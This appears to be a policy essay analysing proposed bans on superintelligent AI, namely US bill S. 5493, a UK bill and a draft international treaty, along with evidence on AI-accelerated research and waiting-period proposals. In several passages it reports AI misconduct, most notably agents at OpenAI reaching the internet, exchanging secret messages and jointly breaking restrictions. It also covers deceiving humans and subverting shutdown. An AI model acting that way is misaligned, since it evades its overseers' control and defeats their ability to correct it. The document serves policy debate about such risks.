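| October 2025 statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all | None | Prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Equal or better | Most domains | Long autonomous operation and potential self-modification | Evaluation by a federal program |
| Sanders and Casar's summary (September 3, 2026) | Equal or better | A broad range of domains or tasks | None, but the ability to disempower humanity also suffices | Permanent ban |
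| S. 5493 (September 23, 2026) | Better | Most domains or tasks | None, but the ability to destroy or disempower humanity also suffices | Permanent ban |

The word "and" makes the Hawley bill's definition much narrower. Suppose that, of 100 systems, 40 can work alone for long periods, 30 match people in most domains and 20 can modify themselves. A definition that requires all three abilities covers at most 20 systems, while one that requires only one of them covers at least 40 and perhaps as many as 90. S. 5493 treats self-modification as a warning sign that is enough by itself for a ban, so Sanders and Casar's test is looser than the Hawley bill's even though it carries a heavier penalty.

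### Which humans and which tasks

The phrase "human cognitive performance" could refer to an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. Existing models probably beat an average adult at most tasks done in writing, and they beat many professionals on exams. Mythos 5.1, for example, easily outscored human experts on virology questions, but it rarely offered new ideas to the experts who tested it. Frontier models may already be illegal superintelligence if the standard is an average adult, but probably not if it is the best specialist, although Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, credits them with mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal.

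The words "domains or tasks" cause a separate problem, because counting domains and counting tasks can give different results. Suppose there are ten domains with 100 tasks in each, and a model beats people at 95 tasks in each of four domains and at 30 in each of the other six. It wins most of the tasks, 560 of 1,000, but is ahead in only four of the ten domains. Read literally, "or" lets a prosecutor choose the count that covers the model.

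Someone also has to write the list of tasks. Test makers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises, and AI has improved fastest at these tasks. A court that relied on existing benchmarks could therefore find that a model beats people at most tasks even if the model could not run a small business for a year. If the list instead counted every task in every occupation, including those that depend on years of personal contact, a developer might stay within the law long after its model had become dangerous. The department could publish an official list, but it would then be deciding much of what Congress had banned.

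The ordinary meaning of the word is changing too. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Since an update on September 30, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) has used that name for the agency's AI work. Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", which describes systems that people already use. Courts would follow the bill's own definition, so the new usage should not affect a prosecution, but it would matter in any law that used the word without defining it. It also makes polls harder to interpret, since a voter who supports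 "banning superintelligence" may have any of these meanings in mind.

### The ability to disempower humanity

The other part of the definition covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This fills a gap, because a system that is worse than people at most tasks could still be extremely dangerous if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion and biology. But the words "plan and carry out" appear to exclude specialized tools like the small virus-design model in the earlier example, which does no planning but might help someone kill millions of people.

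Nobody has shown that an existing model meets this test, and nobody can safely run the test. A prosecutor would have to argue from the model's smaller abilities, such as whether it can copy itself to other computers, raise money and deceive the people who watch it. The result would also depend on what the model has access to, because the same model can do almost nothing on an isolated computer and a great deal with 1,000 servers and a bank account. An official who tested the model in isolation might clear a system that became illegal as soon as its owner connected it to those resources.

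The September 3 summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity. Undermining a government takes far less than disempowering humanity. A campaign of forged documents could do it, and existing models can write those. A sensible judge would read the example in light of the main phrase and require something close to a loss of human control, but the sponsors would do better to drop "undermining" than to rely on that reading.

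### Six warning signs

Since neither part of the definition is easy to test, much of the bill's practical effect comes from its list of precursors. Hernandez recommended this approach. Del Schlangen quoted the key provisions in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. When they announced the bill, the sponsors also proposed banning systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

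| Warning sign | Evidence about existing models | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI already speeds up research at Anthropic | How much of the research, and how much faster |
| Hacking into computers | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped a security firm find a critical flaw in PHP | Whether authorized security work counts |
| Helping to design weapons | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, as a precaution | Whom the model helps, and compared with what |
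| Deceiving humans | Any model that can bluff in a card game can do this | Whether an ability is enough without a tendency |
| Modifying its own functions | AI agents can rewrite the code and instructions that they run on | What counts as a function |

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models as its sponsors describe them. In their press release, Sanders and Casar said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. A court would not treat the press release as part of the statute, but a prosecutor could readily quote it against a company, and the company's lawyers would have to plan for that.

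The evidence on AI research mostly supports Schlangen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in a period up to October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without it would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier pace. By this rough calculation, AI made progress at least a third faster. It is unclear whether a third counts as "greatly". "Automate" has no such qualifier, though "the process" might mean the whole process, from choosing a question to releasing a model. If automating any part of the process counts, so does a script that tries out training settings overnight, which students have used for years.

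The words "could lead to" can make the ban either wider or narrower. If the six items are only examples, any other characteristic that could lead to superintelligence would count too, including the ability to learn from text. If the six are the whole list, the phrase might mean that a listed ability counts only when it could lead to superintelligence. That reading would exempt an email program that updates its own spam rules, even though it modifies its own functions. It would do little to exempt a frontier model, because the model's developer may well be trying to reach superintelligence. A drafter could remove the doubt by writing that the characteristics "are" the six, and that each counts only above a stated level.

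A warning sign is of little use if nearly every model has it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 frontier models would lead to superintelligence, and that all 10 can deceive people, as can 85 of the other 90. Learning that a model can deceive people then raises the chance that it is one of the 10 from 10 percent to only 10.5 percent (10 in 95). If a stricter test, such as whether a model deceives its own developer to avoid being shut down, identified the same 10 and only 18 of the others, the chance would be 36 percent. California's incident-reporting rule already uses a narrower test of this kind.

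### Who would break the law

According to Reason, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company. The bill therefore covers all the stages that the laws on released models miss. It would apply to a company that posts somebody else's model for download, and the criminal who breaks into the water utility would be liable for having the model as well as for the break-in.

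It would also cover a safety team that trains a model to conceal its actions, because deceiving humans is on the list. Possession would cover a university that keeps a copy of a capable open-weight model to study its flaws, and perhaps an outside auditor who receives a copy for testing. Funding plainly covers investing in a frontier laboratory. Whether it also covers a pension fund that owns shares in the laboratory's parent company, or a customer who pays $20 a month, is less clear.

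The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that the September 3 summary does not define but that usually means a court forces a company to dissolve. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk. That is a reasonable standard for a catastrophic danger, and it gives developers less reason to avoid testing than a requirement of knowledge would. But a person can consciously disregard a risk only if it is reasonably clear what the risk is. That is clear to someone assembling a bomb but less clear to a developer starting a large training run today. The developer knows that the finished model will probably be able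 to speed up some AI research, and on a broad reading of the bill that knowledge would be enough to convict.

The pause is much easier to apply. According to Stan, it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, begins at once, and ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. S. 5493 would stop development at the same threshold where the EU AI Act imposes duties. At the rental price in the earlier example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so the pause would reach many companies besides the few at the frontier. It also has no fixed end date, so a Congress or president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and the phrase "fully staffed" would give a developer little basis for a challenge in court.

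After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. But the ban on precursors would remain. If every frontier model has at least one of the six characteristics, the department could not lawfully approve any of them, and the pause would be permanent for those models. The sponsors' summary includes a possible way out, in which the agency supervises "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Developers can train a model to refuse to use an ability, but reliably removing the ability is much harder, particularly when it relies on general skills such as programming. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that AI could lead to "medical breakthroughs". Smaller and specialized models might deliver some of those, but the bill would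 probably exclude the strongest general models from the work.

### Objections to a permanent ban

Some critics of S. 5493 accept much of the sponsors' diagnosis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has spent years warning about the AI industry, and in 2023 he asked the Senate for an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still supports an agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He says a permanent, unilateral ban on research goes too far.

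Marcus wrote on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had narrowed the definition. The bill prohibits systems rather than research, so a mathematician could still publish a theorem about superintelligence. But AI researchers learn mostly by building and testing systems, so a ban on possessing a kind of system also prevents most experiments on it. Marcus's point about permanence is stronger. The October 2025 statement would lift its prohibition once there was scientific agreement and public support, whereas under S. 5493 Congress would have to repeal the law. Adding those two conditions to the bill would not fully solve the problem, because scientists would struggle to agree that a system is safe if nobody may build one.

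His other adjective, "unilateral", concerns what a national ban can achieve. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. S. 5493 would bar Americans from possessing such a model if it had a listed characteristic, but would not stop anyone abroad from improving it. To address this, the sponsors would have the new department work with the State Department toward international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favors an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

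The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with funding from technology companies, represents an older line of criticism. In its 2023 principles for AI regulation, it advised governments to define AI carefully, regulate how systems perform rather than how developers build them, and make sure that each rule's benefits exceed its costs. S. 5493 conflicts with most of this advice because it forbids systems for abilities they have never used to harm anyone. ITIF's approach works well when a regulator can observe bad performance and correct it. It works much less well when a system's first serious failure might leave no chance for correction, which is the case the bill's sponsors have in mind.

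### The case for a broad definition

The sponsors may well want to cover existing models, since their case rests on events that have already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In the incident it describes at most length, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If these are the systems that worry the sponsors, then they intend the bill to cover current AI, as Schlangen found it does.

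Some people in the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. Cerón Uribe argued that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking personally, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Their endorsements show that some people who understand the technology oppose superintelligence, but they do not settle whether the bill's wording is right.

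Supporters also argue that a sharp definition would arrive too late. The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's arguments that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

Slow enforcement can make a ban take effect too late. Suppose the law bans any system that beats people at 500 of 1,000 tasks, the best model beats them at 50 more tasks each month, and testing and a court hearing take six months. If officials open a case when a model reaches 500, the best model will be at 800 by the time they win. To finish by 500, they would have to start at 200, when the model still looks harmless. If progress doubles to 100 tasks a month, even a case opened at zero would end too late, with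 the best model at 600. Officials would have to decide faster or stop development while they decide, which is the reasoning behind a pause.

This is a good argument for acting on precursors and for a pause, but a weaker one for the particular list in S. 5493. An early trigger has to be set below the danger level, but it can still be precise. For example, a law could ban models that complete a stated share of a frontier laboratory's research without human help, and set that share well below 100 percent. As for expert interpretation, courts do handle contested categories, but a defendant usually faces less than 20 years in prison for a mistake.

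The sponsors also say that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause scaling or delay deployment. Each promise applied only if the company could not make its models safe. The ban on precursors has no such condition, so it would outlaw a model for what it can do, however good its safeguards. Supporters can reply that nobody has shown any safeguards to be good enough. Even if that is true, the bill's charter system could require developers to prove their safeguards without a list of forbidden abilities.

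### Tegmark and Ball on the burden of proof

A debate on the podcast *Doom Debates* in late 2025 centered on the burden of proof. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to face the same requirement as drug companies, which must show a regulator that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Legislators would then have less need for a perfect definition of superintelligence, because a company that could not show its system was safe could not go ahead.

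Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy, replied that superintelligence is too vague a concept to ban and that a law against it could easily stop systems that people would want. He preferred to rely on liability and on rules that develop as the risks become clearer. Tegmark put the chance of disaster without regulation above 90 percent and Ball put it far below 1 percent, so they would probably have disagreed about a ban even with a perfect definition of superintelligence.

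Tegmark's comparison is useful, but drug regulators have two advantages over AI regulators. US law defines a drug largely by its intended use, such as treating a disease, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Drug companies can also test a product on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, and a bad result harms only the volunteers. A developer can test a model in isolation, but the test may itself be dangerous if the model could escape. Ball prefers liability, but courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Tegmark fears.

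The charter system in S. 5493 resembles Tegmark's proposal more closely than the permanent ban does. A compute threshold determines who has to apply, and the department can refuse systems it considers unsafe, so the definition of superintelligence hardly matters at that stage. The ban would change the outcome only for systems the department would otherwise have approved. Supporters still have a reason to want the ban, because a president who believes, as Trump told the United Nations, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" might appoint officials who approve everything, and a statutory ban would bind those officials. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" limited to AI that improves itself.

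### The British bill

A bill in the United Kingdom would also ban superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a supporter of the bill who called superintelligence "a force so uncontrollable" that developing it within the country would endanger national security. The speaker said it could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations while "under no one's command". The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

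The speech focuses on loss of control, whereas the first part of the American definition compares a system's performance with that of people. A statute that used control as its test would allow a highly capable system that reliably obeyed its operators, but might ban a mediocre one that escaped them. This test is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear. It would not necessarily cover fewer systems, though, because the agents that got onto the internet at OpenAI were also outside their developer's control for nearly two weeks. A drafter would have to specify how much control a developer must keep, over what, and how an official could check it before the system runs.

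A ban on development "within the UK's borders" would not cover a British company that trains its model in a data center abroad, or British customers who use an American system over the internet. S. 5493 also covers possession and deployment, so it would apply to American users of a foreign model. The broader wording makes sense because people can download a dangerous model from another country, but it puts far more people at risk of prosecution.

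## Rules that prohibit research itself

S. 5493 would ban dangerous systems but let researchers keep finding cheaper ways to build them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop part of that research too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI models. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

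### Why limits on training are not enough

The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. At the rental price in the earlier example, a run at the upper limit costs about $1.4 million and one at the lower limit about $14,000. The draft would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. To stop developers from evading the limit by improving old models, the draft also prohibits more than 10^23 operations of further training on any model that predates the agreement.

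Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They call their figures guesses and chose low ones because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

These limits would gradually lose their effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve in four years what 8.1 × 10^25 operations achieve today, and a few months later it would match what a run at California's threshold achieves today. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. The draft requires anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility.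 If that limit also fell to a third each year, it would be less than one chip after three years. Officials would then be monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it could work.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A future approach to AI might need so little computing power that the limits would hardly matter.

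This is a good argument against relying on compute limits for decades, but a much weaker one against relying on them for a short pause. The estimated improvement over two years is ninefold, and legislators could allow for that by setting the first limit nine times lower. The case for banning research therefore depends on the claim that a halt has to be long, which depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

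### Four kinds of restricted research

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- Training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs.
- Methods for training a model across scattered computers, or for getting around the compute limits.
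- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries could not allow prohibited research or assist it by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate models and self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

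The graduate student in the first section would be free to train a small model, since a month on eight chips stays just below 10^22 operations. But the student is testing a method that speeds up learning. If the method cuts compute "dramatically", the experiment becomes restricted research, and the student can find this out only by running it.

The word "dramatically" also leaves a gap. Twenty-three improvements of 5 percent each, none of them dramatic, multiply to a factor of about three, which is the average progress in a year. If the office ignored small improvements, progress could continue almost as before, but restricting them would cover much of the ordinary work in machine learning. Scher and colleagues hope that the restriction can have negligible effects outside AI, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". The two items on chips make that hope doubtful, because better manufacturing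 methods for AI chips often also improve the chips in phones and cars.

Permitting research on particular applications has a similar weakness. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official who read their proposal might well have approved it as applied research, though the transformer turned out to be the kind of breakthrough the draft is meant to prevent.

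Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad". It covers any computer system whose tasks call for thinking, planning or learning, or for acting in the physical, social or online world. They say it needs refinement to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition, but they kept it broad because a treaty limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by some other method. The breadth does little harm in the training rules, which apply only above a minimum of 10^22 operations, more than any spellchecker needs. The definition matters more in the restrictions on research, which have no such minimum.

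Their treatment of superintelligence is better drafted than the one in S. 5493. Like part of that bill's definition, theirs depends on the ability to destroy humanity, but they also presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count operations.

### Who decides, and who checks

The international office would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions, and propose changes to the definition. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the boundary of restricted research for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could block it.

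This arrangement could keep up with the science far better than a statute, but it gives researchers little warning. An experiment could become illegal within days, and each country would have to punish violations severely enough to deter them. The right to ask the office for a ruling helps if the office answers quickly and researchers who rely on its answers are safe from prosecution, but the draft guarantees neither.

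For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the draft would let developers use only techniques on an approved list. Even for a run that cost $14,000, they would have to show their code and data to the agreement's staff and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Verifying that nobody is doing prohibited research is harder than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year at suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small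 group using common hardware to explore a new approach might still escape notice.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The draft mostly restricts the training of new models and leaves people free to use existing ones. Scher and colleagues could defend this in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up progress toward superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control what finished models do. By late 2026, AI was already doing a good deal of that research.

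The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was an index that combines Anthropic's benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI provides 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2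 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The tests also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, and the results may not carry over to messier work (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

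Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Scher and colleagues give much the same reason for restricting publication, which would also prevent outsiders from checking conclusions.

### Proposals to slow automated research

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later,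 not for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Representative Casar and Sanders have a larger bill that would ban any system able to automate AI research. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. A short bill would avoid the arguments over what superintelligence means, but its scope would depend entirely on how it defined self-improvement.

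In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause and instead proposes that a company that has trained a much stronger model be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, during which it will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

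Unlike the draft treaty, these proposals would let people investigate any subject and publish what they found. They would restrict only the use of AI to do the work.

### Between a coding assistant and a self-improving system

A law restricting the use of AI to develop AI needs to draw a line somewhere between two extremes. Programmers at AI companies have used coding assistants for years, and few people want to prosecute them for it. At the other extreme, an AI system might design, train and test its successor with no human involved.

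Regulators could look at how independently the AI works. Anthropic says its models at first suggested code for its engineers to copy, began to run code themselves in 2025, and worked alone for longer periods in 2026. A company's records show each of these stages, but the degree of independence doesn't separate harmless work from dangerous work. An agent that spends a night fixing a website works more independently than one that answers a single brilliant question about training methods, though the answer may be more dangerous.

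A law that required a person to approve each change to a new model's training would keep humans involved, at least formally. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spends the same number of hours on review therefore has an eighth of the time for each line. The law would have to define a genuine review, or a company could comply by having someone approve every change without examining it.

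Another option is to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a threshold in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. A model reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

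The drafter would also have to specify whether to measure researchers' labor or the models' progress, because the two can speed up by very different amounts at the same company. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which abilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without extra compute would require three units from better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of computers stays the same, labor has to increase by the square of three, or nine times. Cotra's own range is four to nine, and rises to about ten after allowing for the fact that easy discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the volume of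 code that AI has at least doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. By the Anthropic staff's figure, a statutory threshold of "five times" would cover the company if it referred to researchers' labor but not if it referred to the models' progress.

A precise threshold can also make a small disagreement decisive. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The confidence interval ran from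 1.5 to 2.8, so neither a regulator nor the company could prove its case in court. The figures also describe the past year, so a ban that took effect at two would start after the acceleration had begun.

| Where the line falls | What officials would check | Position at Anthropic in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs code without help | Software records | Crossed in 2025 | Covers ordinary programming |
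| AI changes a model's training without human review | Approval records | Not public | Review can become a formality |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Benchmark trends | At or near the line | Wide margin of error, and known only afterwards |
| AI makes major contributions to the most important training work alone | Which decisions people still make | Not crossed, according to METR | May come too late |
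| A new model helps with research before a waiting period ends | Dates and access records | 14-day wait, adopted voluntarily | The previous model may be nearly as good |

Amodei's waiting period is the easiest of these to enforce, because an inspector can compare the date when training ended with the date when researchers first used the model. The law must still define the end of training and "much stronger." A company that never stops training a model could argue that the wait has not begun, so the law should also forbid using unfinished versions for research. A company could also avoid the wait by splitting one large upgrade into several small ones, none of which is "much stronger" than the last.

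The delay may be modest. If a new model makes research 10 percent faster than the old one, a 60-day wait sets the company back about five and a half days. If it doubles the speed, the same wait sets the company back 30 days. The rule therefore slows large jumps more than small ones, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod". *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day version delayed it by 37 days.

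In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal, naming the draft by Scher and colleagues as one candidate. Someone who expects the safety problems to take a year or two could reasonably prefer the waiting period, which would restrict far fewer people.

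### What happened with gain-of-function research

American officials have tried before to define a dangerous kind of research. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and the controversial ones make it more infectious or more deadly. In 2011, researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared such work could start a pandemic, while supporters said it would help scientists recognize one coming.

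In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

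The MERS projects show that the wording was too broad. Ordinary mice do not get sick from MERS, so researchers adapted the virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs. Because the wording applied to mammals, making the virus more harmful to mice was enough to halt the work. The researchers objected that adapting a virus to mice does not make it more dangerous to people, and that they could not develop treatments without sick animals.

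In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects, under a much narrower definition. It covered enhancing pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and it excluded vaccine production and the surveillance of natural viruses. Only a handful of projects went to review. An NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses did not. In one of its experiments, mice with a human receptor became sicker from a combined virus than from the original. The NIH had decided in advance that the definition did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

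Scientists also disagreed about the baseline for judging whether a virus had been enhanced. In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. In one test, the new virus killed 80 percent of the mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. Critics considered the new virus an enhancement of Omicron, but the university considered it a weaker version of the original strain.

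A policy published in May 2024 addressed some of these gaps. Its new definition applied regardless of which pathogen an experiment started from, which would have removed the NIH's reason for excluding the bat viruses. It also lowered the required severity from "highly virulent" to moderate or severe disease, and added experiments that help a pathogen evade existing immunity.

This policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covers work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including resistance to a useful treatment and a change in which species a pathogen can infect. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five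 years.

That summer, the journal *Nature* reported that the NIH was suspending dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Laboratories commonly grow drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how resistance develops, which matches one of the seven outcomes. Whether the work was "dangerous" depended almost entirely on how officials interpreted "significant societal consequences", and microbiologists complained that the phrase gave them little guidance. The 120 days ended in September 2025 without a replacement policy, and under the order the suspension stays in force until officials complete one.

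The government used four definitions in eleven years, and each change corrected one error but risked another. Biologists also have advantages that AI researchers lack, since they work with named organisms and can often measure in animals whether a virus has become more harmful. AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a training method brings superintelligence closer.

The consequences were also milder, because all four policies worked mainly through federal grants. A mistake usually led to a laboratory losing its funding rather than a scientist going to prison. Withholding grants would have little effect on frontier AI, since private companies fund most of the research. An AI law would need direct prohibitions, so an error in its wording would do more harm.

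### Objections to banning research, and the replies

Researchers who study AI safety need capable models to experiment on, so a ban might stop the work that would allow governments to lift it. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's staff authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the training limits. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, and many of their experiments would require no approval because they need far less than 10^22 operations of further training. But researchers could not study how dangerous behavior develops in stronger models, because those models would not exist.

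AI companies have suggested that AI could do the safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that people may have no way to know whether to trust the answers. METR's estimate makes automated safety research more plausible than it was in 2025, but the same AI skills would speed up the research that the treaty aims to stop.

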